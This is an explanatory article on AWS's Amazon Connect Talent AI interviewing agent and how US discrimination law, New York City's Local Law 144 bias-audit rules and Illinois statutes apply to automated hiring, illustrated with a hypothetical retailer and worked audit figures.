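# Amazon Connect Talent and the laws on automated hiring interviews

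## What Amazon Connect Talent does and which steps hiring law regulates

Amazon Connect Talent is an AI agent that interviews job applicants by voice, scores their answers and passes the scores and transcripts to a human recruiter. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, makes it for employers that hire in bulk, such as warehouses, hotels, call centres and shops before Christmas. "Agent" here means generative software that carries out several steps, in this case interviewing and then scoring, without a person directing each one.

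AWS opened the product to customers on 28 April 2026 in preview, a trial stage before general sale. AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (2026) advertised a system that can evaluate hundreds of candidates at once. Customers must request access, and the trial is free. AWS appears not to have announced a general release since. The Connect news at the end of November, which Wheatley reported in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (2026), concerned a sister product for call centres.

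General discrimination law covers any way of choosing staff, whether a manager's hunch, a written test or a tool like Amazon Connect Talent. Some cities and states and the European Union also have newer rules specifically for hiring software. AWS stresses that recruiters make the final decision on every hire. Whether that takes the tool outside the newer rules depends on how each rule describes the software's part in a decision, and on what the recruiter actually does with the scores.

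### A late entrant to an established market

AI interviews existed before AWS offered them. TechTarget's *Amazon Connect Talent* traces the technology from the chatbot interviews of the past decade to agents that score an applicant's skills, experience and temperament. McDonald's screens applicants with bots from Paradox, and Starbucks uses one from Sapia.ai. HireVue, another vendor of hiring software, launched a voice-based interviewer seven weeks after AWS's preview and advertised it as "grounded in validated hiring science" (HireVue, 2026). Vendors in this industry commonly appeal to science, and AWS does too.

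Josh Bersin, an independent analyst of HR technology, told TechTarget that AWS's arrival surprised him. He said Google and Facebook had both tried to get into recruiting software because they thought it was easy, but it isn't, because HR departments want to customise what they buy. He said AWS's technology is probably good but wondered "if it's worth Amazon's time". He was positive about AI interviews for high-turnover jobs in general, because managers in those businesses get many applications and have little time to talk to applicants.

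Colleen Aubrey, the AWS senior vice president in charge of the new applications, is not certain they will succeed either. She told GeekWire that their launch was "a day zero" moment and that with luck AWS would have "some hits in this collection of four". The four are the hiring tool, the call-centre product and one application each for supply chains and health care.

AWS's selling point against its older rivals is Amazon's experience as an employer. Pasquale DeMaio, the AWS vice president who runs the hiring product, told TechTarget that the company had based it on Amazon's own AI hiring systems, and described the AI as "less judgmental" than people. Amazon hired 250,000 seasonal workers for its 2025 peak season, but that figure is no evidence that the scores identified people who went on to do the job well, at Amazon or at other employers.

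### One interview, from the job description to the recruiter's screen

A hypothetical retailer needs shop staff for the winter season. Four hundred people apply, and all take the AI interview. Recruiters then advance 100 applicants to the next stage, nearly all from the top of the score list. This process is the same everywhere, but the laws that apply to the retailer depend on where its jobs and applicants are.

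Amazon Connect Talent starts with a job description. According to Amazon, AI agents use it to identify the competencies the job requires, and write structured questions to test them and criteria for judging the answers. A competency is a job-related skill, such as dealing with an angry customer, and a competency score is the rating an AI agent later gives an applicant on that skill. The recruiter reviews the plan and must approve it before the system contacts anyone. Recruiters can also change the competencies and questions at this stage, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent FAQs*.

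This approval deserves more attention than a busy recruiter may give it, because it determines how applicants will be scored. Suppose the retailer's job description includes "communicates clearly", and the agent turns this into a competency with fluency as one of its criteria. An applicant who stutters, or who speaks English as a second language, may lose points for a trait that matters little for stacking shelves. The recruiter could remove the criterion at the approval stage, but once the interviews have started, it applies to all 400 people.

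After approval, the system sends the invitations automatically. Applicants can interview at any hour they choose and need only a phone with a web browser. Amazon gives the example of a parent who interviews at nine in the evening after putting the children to bed. The retailer can add an assessment of skills such as problem-solving, logic and listening. The agents write and score this assessment too.

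The interview usually lasts 10 to 20 minutes. In Amazon's illustration of the screen, the agent asks the candidate to describe a time they went above and beyond for a customer. It then adapts its next question to the answer. For example, it might ask for detail after a vague reply or move on after a full one.

AWS calls this a structured interview. In personnel psychology, that term usually means that every candidate gets the same questions and every interviewer grades the answers against the same guide, so that candidates can be compared. An agent that generates questions as it goes departs from this method to some degree, since two applicants for the same job can get different follow-ups and so different chances to show what they know. AWS describes the evaluation as consistent across all candidates, and the grading criteria may stay constant. But the retailer would need to compare transcripts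 to find out how much the questions varied and whether some kinds of applicant got easier ones.

Next, the agent scores the answers. AWS writes in its FAQs that the agents "analyze responses", but doesn't specify whether they use only the transcript or also the sound of the voice. A transcript leaves out accent, pitch and hesitation, though it can still contain errors when the software recognizes a person's speech poorly. Software that graded the audio directly could score people differently because of their accent. TechTarget lists "fewer issues with accents" among the advantages of AI interviewing, but gives no data.

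Finally, the recruiter opens a dashboard that shows competency scores, full transcripts, notes and the agent's stated reasons for each score, but not names or résumés. TechRepublic's *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Into AI Tools for Hiring* quotes Aubrey as saying this is meant to promote objectivity by "focusing on skills and competencies, not demographics".

The anonymity is incomplete. Recruiters can play the interview recordings, and a voice often reveals the speaker's sex and approximate age, and sometimes where they grew up. A transcript can also reveal personal details, such as when an applicant mentions a pregnancy or a church. The product also sends its results back to the employer's applicant tracking system, the database a company uses to manage applications, which ordinarily lists people by name. The dashboard may still be useful in keeping a recruiter from sorting applicants by surname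 at first glance, but it cannot guarantee that the recruiter decides without knowing who the applicants are.

### AWS's promises and the employer's share

AWS's claim about human control matters most for the law. AWS says in its FAQs that recruiters "make the final call on who to hire". DeMaio told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the software "hands off to a human recruiter" after the screening and the interview.

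The retailer's 400 interviews, at 10 to 20 minutes each, produce between 67 and 133 hours of recordings. Reading each transcript for five minutes would take 33 hours, most of a working week. That is feasible, but employers buy the product to save this kind of time, and a recruiter with shifts to fill before December will probably start at the top of the list and stop when there are enough names. In that case, a person makes each of the 100 decisions to advance someone, but the score alone determines the outcome for most of the other 300 applicants, because nobody opens their transcripts.

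AWS's contract with its customers makes the claim more cautiously. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that records changes in companies' terms, reproduces the clauses on Connect Talent as they stood on 28 May 2026. AWS writes that the product "is not intended to serve as the sole basis for employment decisions" and that the customer must review all of its output before using it in such a decision. The "sole basis" condition is easy to meet, since a recruiter who glances at a score and a line of notes before clicking "reject" could argue that the product wasn't the only basis. The duty to review all output is stricter, and the retailer that never opens 300 transcripts may well be in breach of it. But the customer owes that duty to AWS, so an applicant gains nothing from it directly.

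AWS's product page, *Amazon Connect Talent*, also advertises a complete audit trail for every candidate interaction, and scores with "nothing hidden, everything explainable". Such a log would help a retailer reconstruct what happened to a particular applicant. A bias audit is a separate check, in which an independent auditor compares how a tool selects or scores people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. A retailer could have a perfect log of 400 interviews and still not know about a large gap between men and women, because nobody has calculated it. The explanation that the agent writes for a score also does not prove that the score is right, and may not describe how the software arrived at it.

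AWS offers applicants "clear communication throughout", a phrase that could cover almost anything. *在数十亿个Agent运行之前，亚马逊先让Agent学会了管库存和招人* (李, 2026), published on the Chinese technology site DoNews, includes an exchange from a demonstration in Beijing in late May. In it, the software introduces itself to the candidate as the AI interviewer and goes straight to the first question. The introduction lets applicants know that the interviewer is a machine, but only once the interview has begun. It leaves out what the machine will score, who will see the result and whether another kind of interview is available.

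During the preview, the product works in English, Portuguese, French, Italian, German and Spanish, which would suit employers across much of western Europe and Latin America. However, AWS hosts it only in Virginia and Oregon, so an Italian retailer that used it would be sending its applicants' answers to the United States.

By default, the contract also lets AWS store and use interview content to develop and improve Connect Talent, and keep it for that purpose outside the region the customer chose. AWS may use the content for other AWS and Amazon machine-learning technologies only if it is not personal data. The customer can refuse all of this through a setting in its AWS account, but the applicant cannot and depends on the retailer to do so.

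AWS describes its assessments as "designed to predict candidate success" but publishes no validation data, meaning evidence that people with higher scores do better in the job. It says it intends to reduce human preconceptions but publishes no results of bias tests by sex, race, age or disability. Its public material also does not explain what happens when an applicant cannot do a spoken interview with a machine, for example because they are deaf or have a speech impairment. AWS may have all of this information and share it with customers privately, but an applicant cannot check, and neither can a retailer that has only read the website.

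### Two kinds of discrimination

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination by employers. The first, disparate treatment, means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or religion. The case depends mainly on the employer's motive. Examples include a recruiter who skips applicants with foreign-sounding names and a retailer that tells its software to give women lower scores.

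Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Supreme Court recognised the idea in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, where a power company required high-school diplomas and test scores for jobs that did not need them. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main federal statute on employment discrimination in 1991. A claim under that statute has up to three stages. First, the applicant identifies a practice and shows that it produces a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose with less harm and that the employer refuses to adopt.

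For example, suppose 200 women and 200 men apply to the retailer, and 40 women and 60 men advance. The women's success rate is 20 per cent and the men's is 30 per cent, so women advance at two thirds of the men's rate. If sex had no bearing on the outcome, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance in about one in fifty such hiring rounds. These figures are enough to raise the question of disparate impact, but not to settle it. The retailer could still defend its scores by showing that they measure something the job requires.

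The lack of published validation data would be a problem here, because the retailer would have to get the evidence from AWS or produce its own. Amazon's experience with its own jobs might not apply to store jobs. Consistency, the benefit AWS mentions most often, is little help, because a test can treat every applicant identically and still require something irrelevant to the job that one group is less likely to have, as the diploma rule in *Griggs* did.

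Hiding names on the dashboard makes disparate treatment by the recruiter harder, but it does not remove a disparity already in the scores. A recruiter who follows those scores will pass the disparity on.

### Developer and deployer

Each interview involves at least two companies, and the newer laws give them different duties. The company that builds and supplies the tool, here AWS, is called the developer in US state law and the provider in EU law. The organisation that uses the tool on applicants, here the retailer, is called the deployer.

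The labels are simpler than the actual division of work between AWS and the retailer. AWS supplies the models, the interviewing agent and the scoring method, while the retailer supplies the job description, may rewrite the questions and approves the plan. If women score badly because of a criterion that the agent proposed and the recruiter approved without much scrutiny, each company can blame the other. Bersin remarks that HR departments insist on customising their software. This matters legally because every change gives the employer a larger part in designing the test.

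AWS has tried to use its contract to make the customer responsible for limiting bias. ConductAtlas' *Connect Talent bias monitoring obligation* quotes the clause, which was still in AWS's terms on 2 October 2026. It requires the customer to use the product in a way that "limits bias or disparate impact discrimination" and to monitor the output for signs of either. Under the same part of the contract, AWS's own efforts against bias do not relieve the customer of this duty, and the customer alone must determine whether the product meets its legal obligations. On the product page, however, AWS says the tool will "help your organization comply with hiring requirements".

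In a contract of this kind, the two companies can agree on which of them pays a cost. The contract does not bind an applicant who never agreed to it, and it cannot cancel a duty that a statute places on a developer.

### Four points at which the law attaches

The retailer's legal duties gather at four moments in the process, and AWS's contract assigns the work at each of them to the retailer.

Notice, consent and accommodation come **before the interview**. Applicants may have a right to know that software will interview and score them, or to refuse. Someone who cannot manage a spoken interview needs a way to ask for a different one. The system sends its 400 invitations automatically, so the retailer has to put any notice and any offer of an alternative in the invitation or the job advertisement. It would be too late once a recruiter checks the dashboard the next morning. AWS requires its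 customers to give applicants legally adequate privacy notices, obtain any necessary consent and comply with disability law. Some rules also require an employer to test the tool before using it on anyone.

**During the recording**, wiretap and biometric laws can apply to the candidate's voice. Wiretap laws, originally written for telephone taps, can require consent before a company records or listens in on a conversation. Biometric laws cover voiceprints, which are measurements of a voice that can identify the speaker. An ordinary recording is not a voiceprint, but software can make one from it. AWS mentions no such function in its FAQs, though it lists both wiretap and biometrics laws among those its customers must obey. AWS's *Electronic Communication Notice and Consent Terms* (2026), which also apply to Connect Talent, require customers to comply with communications-privacy laws such as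 California's Invasion of Privacy Act.

**Scoring** is subject to the rules on both kinds of discrimination, and to any duty to audit the tool or to keep a person in charge of the decision. The retailer can't tell from the anonymous dashboard alone whether women or older applicants score lower, because it doesn't show applicants' sex or age. Somebody at the retailer must match the scores to demographic records held elsewhere, preferably somebody who isn't involved in choosing whom to advance. With 400 applicants, the figures for small groups will also be unreliable. If only eight applicants belong to a particular ethnic group, one more or one fewer success changes that group's rate by more than 12 percentage points.

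**After rejection**, 300 people may be able to ask what part the software played, have wrong data corrected or get a person to reconsider the result, depending on where they live. A correction could matter a great deal to an applicant who said "I ran the returns desk" but whose transcript reads "I ran to the returns desk". AWS's terms name all three kinds of request and leave it to the customer to set up a process for them. AWS describes a portal where candidates complete their assessments and interviews, but mentions no function in it for seeing a score, disputing a transcript or asking for a human being. The retailer would have to provide these itself and keep the records it needs to answer requests.

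## New York City: yearly bias audits and notice to candidates

New York City bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish the results and notify applicants who live in the city. The City Council passed these requirements in November 2021 as Local Law 144, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing them on 5 July 2023. The law made New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded.

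If the hypothetical retailer's winter jobs are in shops in Brooklyn and Queens, the law applies even if the retailer has its headquarters elsewhere. DCWP's guidance refers to jobs at "an office" in the city, but the statute does not limit the law to office work. The retailer needs an audit before it uses the tool for any city job. It must notify only applicants who live in the city, so one who would commute from New Jersey may never hear about the software.

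### Which software the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) as a process, derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, that issues a "simplified output" such as a score. The definition applies only if employers use that output to "substantially assist or replace" their own discretion in hiring or promotion.

A competency score is a simplified output. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which sets out the detailed rules, includes a rating of a candidate's estimated technical skills among its examples. The rules exclude software that only transcribes an interview, so a transcript does not count as a simplified output. A retailer that used an AI agent only to ask questions and write down the answers would have a good case that it needed no audit.

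The rules also require that a computer "at least in part" identify the inputs to the score and how much each one counts. The retailer might object that a person chose the inputs, because its recruiter approved the competencies. This argument is weak, since AI agents drafted the criteria and the software determines how far each answer satisfies them.

AWS's statement that recruiters make the final decision does not help the retailer much here. The law defines an employment decision as screening candidates, and the rules define screening as determining whether someone should advance. In DCWP's example, an employer that uses software only to screen résumés and schedule interviews needs an audit even though the software doesn't make the final hiring decision. The test is whether the score "substantially assists" the recruiter who decides whom to advance.

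### When the recruiter reads transcripts as well as scores

DCWP recognises three ways for an output to substantially assist a decision:

- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer weighs the output more heavily than any other criterion.
- The employer lets the output overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

A recruiter might sort the 400 applicants by score, carefully read the top 150 transcripts and pick 100 people. The law covers this use, even though the recruiter read the transcript of everyone who advanced, because the recruiter eliminated the other 250 applicants by score alone.

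A second recruiter reads all 400 transcripts before looking at any score, gives each applicant a mark, and then averages that mark with the software's score, giving each equal weight. The score now counts for no more than the recruiter's mark, so this use seems to fall outside the law. If the retailer gave the score 51 per cent of the weight, it would need an audit. However, the recruiter still has to read every transcript, which is the work the retailer bought the software to avoid.

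A third recruiter also reads everything and likes an applicant's answers, but rejects the applicant because of a low score. The law applies because the score overruled a human conclusion. DCWP's 2022 draft, which the City of New York reprints alongside the law, would also have covered a score that modified such a conclusion, but the final rules omit the word "modify". The third test therefore probably doesn't cover a recruiter who thinks a little better of an applicant after seeing a high score.

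Outsiders can't easily check these distinctions. The rules don't specify whether a score's weight is the weight stated in the retailer's written policy or the weight it has in practice. If 95 of the 100 people who advanced had scores in the top 110, few would believe that the recruiter gave the transcripts equal weight. The rules also don't specify how to treat a tool that gives several scores. A retailer could claim that none of five competency scores outweighs the recruiter's reading, even though the five together do.

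The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) observed that the definition appears to let employers skip the audit when their use fits none of the three tests. Each employer initially decides for itself whether its use fits any of them.

### Notice, publication and fines

A covered retailer must give candidates notice at least ten business days before it uses the tool. The notice can go by post or email, in the job advertisement, or in the employment section of the retailer's website. If the retailer sent it with the interview invitation, applicants would have to wait two weeks for the interview, so a retailer in a hurry will probably use its website. A notice posted there in September would cover interviews from October on, even if no applicant had read it.

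The notice must name the job qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess. DCWP allows a website notice that isn't specific to one position. That is a poor fit for software that works out a new set of competencies from each job description, because an applicant for a shop job might learn very little from a notice general enough for every job. Applicants can also find out what type of data the tool collects, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it, either on the website or by written request.

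The notice must explain how to request another selection process or a reasonable accommodation, but the rules do not require the employer to provide another process. An employer can therefore refuse a human interviewer to an applicant who simply dislikes talking to a machine, though an applicant with a speech impairment may have a right to an accommodation under disability law.

Before using the tool, the retailer must publish the date of the audit, a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool. The summary must include the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and each group's rate and ratio. The retailer must keep the summary online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

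The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and for any others on the same day, then $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and so is each failure to notify a candidate. Three weeks of daily interviews without an audit would cost the retailer between $10,000 and $30,500. If 300 of the 400 applicants lived in the city and DCWP counted each missing notice, the fines for those notices, at $500 each, would total $150,000.

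All of these duties fall on the employer. DCWP states in its guidance that the vendor, here AWS, is not responsible for a bias audit of its tool. AWS may commission one from an independent auditor, but the retailer is liable if nobody has commissioned an audit.

### The audit arithmetic

To audit a tool that scores people, the auditor first finds the median score of all applicants. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above that median. Its impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose the retailer's 400 applicants are 220 men and 180 women, and 200 of them score above the median.

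| Group | Applicants | Above the median | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Men | 220 | 121 | 55.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 180 | 79 | 43.9% | 0.80 |

Before rounding, the women's ratio is 0.798. If the scores were unrelated to sex, a gap this wide would occur by chance in about three out of a hundred hiring rounds. If one more woman and one fewer man had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 0.81.

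DCWP's 2022 draft would have had auditors compare average scores instead, which can make a large gap look small. If men averaged 82 points and women 78 on a scale where nearly everyone scored between 70 and 90, the ratio would be 0.95, even though many more men than women might be near the top. The median method avoids this because it depends only on the order of the applicants.

But the 0.80 ratio compares how often women and men score in the top half, and the retailer advances only the top quarter. If the scores of men and women each follow a bell curve with the gap in the table, the top 100 applicants will include about 64 men and 36 women. Men then advance at a rate of 29 per cent and women at 20 per cent, a ratio of 0.69, yet the retailer could truthfully publish 0.80.

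The auditor must repeat the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of race, ethnicity and sex, such as Asian women. Ratios for small groups can be unreliable. In one of DCWP's worked examples, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, but the group has only 12 applicants, three of whom scored above the median.

An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but must explain why and still publish the group's size and rate. With 400 applicants, the exception covers groups of seven or fewer, so the audit must include the ratio for a group of eight even if its rate is unreliable.

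The law does not require audits to compare results by age or disability. These omissions are serious for a voice interview. For example, a tool that gave lower scores to everyone with a stutter could still have an impact ratio of 1.00 for every group in the audit.

### The four-fifths rule and the missing pass mark

Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths (0.80) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, their term for the disparity in a disparate-impact case. The women's ratio of 0.798 is just under that threshold. The threshold is not conclusive, since a smaller gap can still be evidence of adverse impact if it is statistically significant, and a larger one may be weak evidence if it is based on only a few people.

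New York's law sets no such threshold. DCWP explains in its guidance that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". The retailer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and continue interviewing without violating Local Law 144. It might still violate the city's Human Rights Law or Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal statute on employment discrimination. Local Law 144 preserves applicants' right to sue under other laws, so a rejected woman could cite the published ratio in her own case.

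The federal guidelines may not last much longer. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. In July the federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations.

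The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission was under White House review by October. The EEOC appears not to have published a final rule by early December, so the four-fifths rule remains in the guidelines, although the administration that would apply it considers it unlawful.

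Repeal would not end disparate-impact claims, because they rest on Title VII, which an agency cannot change by withdrawing its guidance. The law firm Constangy makes this point in *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) and urges employers to keep monitoring their results. Repeal also would not change the city's formula, because DCWP wrote the impact ratio into its own rules.

A less noticed federal proposal could cause the city more trouble. Local Law 144 takes its racial, ethnic and sex categories from those that employers must report to the EEOC on the EEO-1 form. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish that form, after a 2–1 vote that Greene (2026) described in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. If the proposal becomes final, an employer could argue that no "required" categories remain for an auditor to compare. A court might well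 reject this argument and use the categories in force when the city passed the law. The City Council could settle the matter by listing the categories in the law.

### Finding data for a new tool

The law requires an audit before the retailer uses the software, when the retailer has no results of its own to analyse. Audits ordinarily use historical data, which comes from employers' actual use of the tool on applicants. DCWP allows a first-time user to rely on other employers' data, and its guidance does not require those employers to have hired for similar jobs.

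AWS's preview customers might together have enough interviews for such an audit. Amazon's long experience with its own hiring systems would be less useful, because the data must come from the tool being audited. An earlier system that AWS built the product on is probably not the same tool.

An auditor may instead use test data when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. The test data could come from paid volunteers who take practice interviews. DCWP sets no requirements for test data, but the published summary must explain how the auditor obtained it and why historical data wasn't used. Tests with fluent volunteers in a quiet room would provide little evidence of how the software treats a tired applicant on a bad phone line.

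By the second winter, the first audit may be more than a year old, and the retailer will need another. It can join an audit that pools several employers' data, but only if it gives the auditor the data from its own 400 interviews. It may use test data only if the auditor decides there is still too little historical data. Four hundred interviews may well be enough to compare men with women, but they are too few to compare most combinations of sex and race.

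The retailer can have the tool audited even though the dashboard is anonymous. It can collect sex, race and ethnicity on a separate form that the recruiter never sees, and give the auditor those answers and the applicants' scores, listed by applicant number instead of name.

Applicants who leave the form blank are a harder problem. DCWP does not allow an audit to use inferred demographics, so the retailer can't guess an applicant's sex from a voice or ethnicity from a surname. If 120 of the 400 decline to answer, the auditor calculates the ratios from the other 280 and reports 120 people as unknown. If the women who declined had mostly low scores, the published ratio would be too favourable to the tool, and readers couldn't detect the error.

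### When every employer has a different interview

DCWP's rules treat an AEDT as a single tool that an auditor can test, but employers can use Amazon Connect Talent to create many different interviews. A hotel might score applicants on warmth towards guests, and a warehouse might score them on attention to safety. The agent's follow-up questions also differ from one applicant to the next.

Pooling employers' data can hide large disparities in a tool like this. Suppose the retailer and a hotel each interview 200 men and 200 women. At the retailer, 120 men and 80 women score above the pooled median, while at the hotel 80 men and 120 women do. In the combined audit, 200 men and 200 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1.00. But at the retailer, women score above the median at two thirds the rate of men, and at the hotel the reverse is true. Both companies could still publish the combined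 ratio of 1.00 for their first season.

An audit of the retailer's own data would show the gap between men and women, but not its cause. Women might have been asked harder follow-up questions, the recruiter might have approved a criterion that favours men, or the software might have transcribed some voices badly. To distinguish these causes, the auditor would have to compare the questions that similar applicants received, check transcripts against recordings, and score the same answers again. The rules allow these checks but don't require them, and many retailers will presumably pay only for the required minimum.

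An audit can also become outdated before it expires. The rules let employers rely on an audit for up to a year and do not require a new one when the vendor changes the model or the employer rewrites the questions. In March, a retailer could be relying on figures from the previous October for an interview that now scores different skills.

An audit also does not test whether the scores identify good candidates. Software that scored people at random would, with enough applicants, have impact ratios close to 1.00. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the question for any screening device under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, is defending Title VII and not judging New York's audits, but by that standard the audits leave out the main question.

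### Weak enforcement and what the law has achieved

Few employers have visibly complied. About two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported five companies with public audit results. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators then checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6 per cent) and notices from 13 (3.3 per cent).

These figures are over two years old, and they don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may have used no such software, and others may have concluded that their recruiters gave the scores too little weight for the law to apply. *Null Compliance* treats employers' discretion to make that judgment as a serious weakness, because an outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company broke the law or was exempt.

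In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper reported in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticised how complaints were handled. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where DCWP had found one.

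The Comptroller's office said in a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) that DCWP had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. A system that depends on complaints will miss these cases, since applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know about. DCWP promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

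Critics doubt that applicants would benefit much even if every employer complied. Researchers at Cornell, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports studied the law from the applicant's side and concluded that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Someone who needs a job soon is unlikely to look for a table of impact ratios on an employer's website, and would have little use for it because the employer need not offer another way to apply.

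The law's supporters can reply that it was a first attempt and that most places still require nothing similar. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it a "first-in-the-nation" measure and an example of cities acting because Congress has not. DCWP defends its lack of requirements for test data by saying that this leaves room for good practice to develop in a new field. The law also gives employers a reason to ask vendors for bias results before buying, which gives vendors a reason to have them. This benefit doesn't depend on applicants reading anything, but employers must believe that the city will check.

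The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from DCWP in general, with more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. Levine's best-known move on AI so far is a rule on automated customer service that DCWP proposed in October 2026 (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). It would require businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with an automated system and to offer a person instead. If the city adopts the rule, someone who contacts a retailer about a refund will have a right to reach a person, which Local Law 144 does not give to someone applying for a job there.

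## Illinois and Maryland: notice, consent and voice data

Illinois has separate laws on video interviews, discrimination and biometric data, and a single interview can fall under one of them but not the others. The state does not require bias audits like New York City's. Maryland has one narrow law on facial recognition. To compare these laws, suppose the retailer's winter jobs are now in Chicago shops and its 400 applicants all live in Illinois.

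### A law about video and an interview without pictures

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* took effect on 1 January 2020. It covers an employer that "asks applicants to record video interviews" for jobs in Illinois and uses AI to analyse the videos. Before the interview, the employer must tell applicants that AI may analyse it, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it considers, and get their consent. The employer may not use AI to evaluate anyone who has not consented.

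Applicants consent only to the evaluation described in the employer's explanation. If the employer mentions only the content of the answers, but the software also grades tone of voice, applicants have not agreed to the grading of their tone. The retailer would therefore have to ask AWS whether Connect Talent grades the sound of the voice before it could write an accurate explanation.

The employer may share the videos only with people whose expertise or technology it needs to evaluate the applicant. If an applicant asks, the employer must delete the interview within 30 days and tell everyone who received a copy to delete theirs, including backups. An applicant who has the interview deleted and later consults a lawyer may have destroyed the best evidence that the software misheard an answer. State record-keeping rules require employers to keep application materials for a year, so a retailer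 that received a deletion request would have to work out which records it could delete.

Connect Talent probably falls outside this law, because its interviews have no pictures. The Act does not define "video", but the word ordinarily means moving images. The Act also refers to "applicant-submitted videos", which suits a system where people film and upload their answers but poorly describes a live conversation that AWS's software conducts and records.

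According to the synopsis in LegiScan's *IL HB2557*, the bill originally required notice that AI might analyse an applicant's "facial expressions". The enacted version dropped those words and covers AI analysis of video interviews in general, so it applies even to software that ignores the picture and scores only the words. An applicant could fairly ask why the same software should need consent only when the camera is on. But that is a reason for legislators to change the Act, and they kept the word "video" when they added a reporting section that took effect in 2022.

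Some vendors are more cautious than the Act requires. Greenhouse's *Voice AI Data Processing FAQ* tells employers that, when the Act's deletion rule applies, Greenhouse will delete audio, transcripts and scores as well as video. The retailer could voluntarily adopt the Act's notice, consent and deletion rules at little cost. It would have to follow them if it asked the 100 successful applicants to upload short videos and used AI to analyse them.

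### A reporting duty that no employer has met

The Illinois General Assembly's *820 ILCS 42/20*, added in 2022, applies only to an employer that "relies solely" on AI analysis of a video interview to choose whom to see in person. The employer must report the race and ethnicity of the applicants who did and did not get an in-person interview, and of those hired. The state's commerce department must then report each year on whether the data shows racial bias.

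The Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025) recorded no submissions for the year to November 2024, and the department's letters of 2023 and 2024 reported none for the two years before that, so the department has had nothing to analyse. Employers may have broken the law, or may never have used AI in this way. But the reporting duty applies only to employers that rely "solely" on AI, and that condition is as easy to avoid as the "sole basis" condition in AWS's contract. If Connect Talent did record video, AWS's statement that recruiters make the final decision would help the retailer more here than in New York, where an audit is required if the score outweighs every other factor.

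### The ban on discriminatory effects

The Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's general discrimination law, is a more serious matter for the retailer. Since 1 January 2026, an amendment known as House Bill 3773 has prohibited employers from using AI in recruitment, hiring and other employment decisions if the AI "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" based on a protected class (Illinois General Assembly, *775 ILCS 5/2-102*, current text).

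The amendment applies regardless of whether anyone intended to discriminate or whether a person or a machine made the final choice. The retailer could still argue that its recruiter ignored the scores and that the disparity had another cause, but it would need evidence of what the recruiter did. AWS's general description of the product would not provide that evidence.

The protected classes include age (40 and over) and disability, both of which New York's audits leave out. Suppose 80 of the 400 applicants are 40 or over and 12 of them (15 per cent) advance, compared with 88 of the 320 younger applicants (27.5 per cent). These figures could be the start of a claim in Illinois.

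The amendment doesn't mention the defence that a practice is job-related. *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*, from the human resources association SHRM, calls the amendment a "blanket ban" on AI tools that subject people to discrimination. A court might still interpret "discrimination" as allowing the usual defences, since otherwise a fair test of lifting ability that is lawful when a supervisor scores it could be unlawful when software does.

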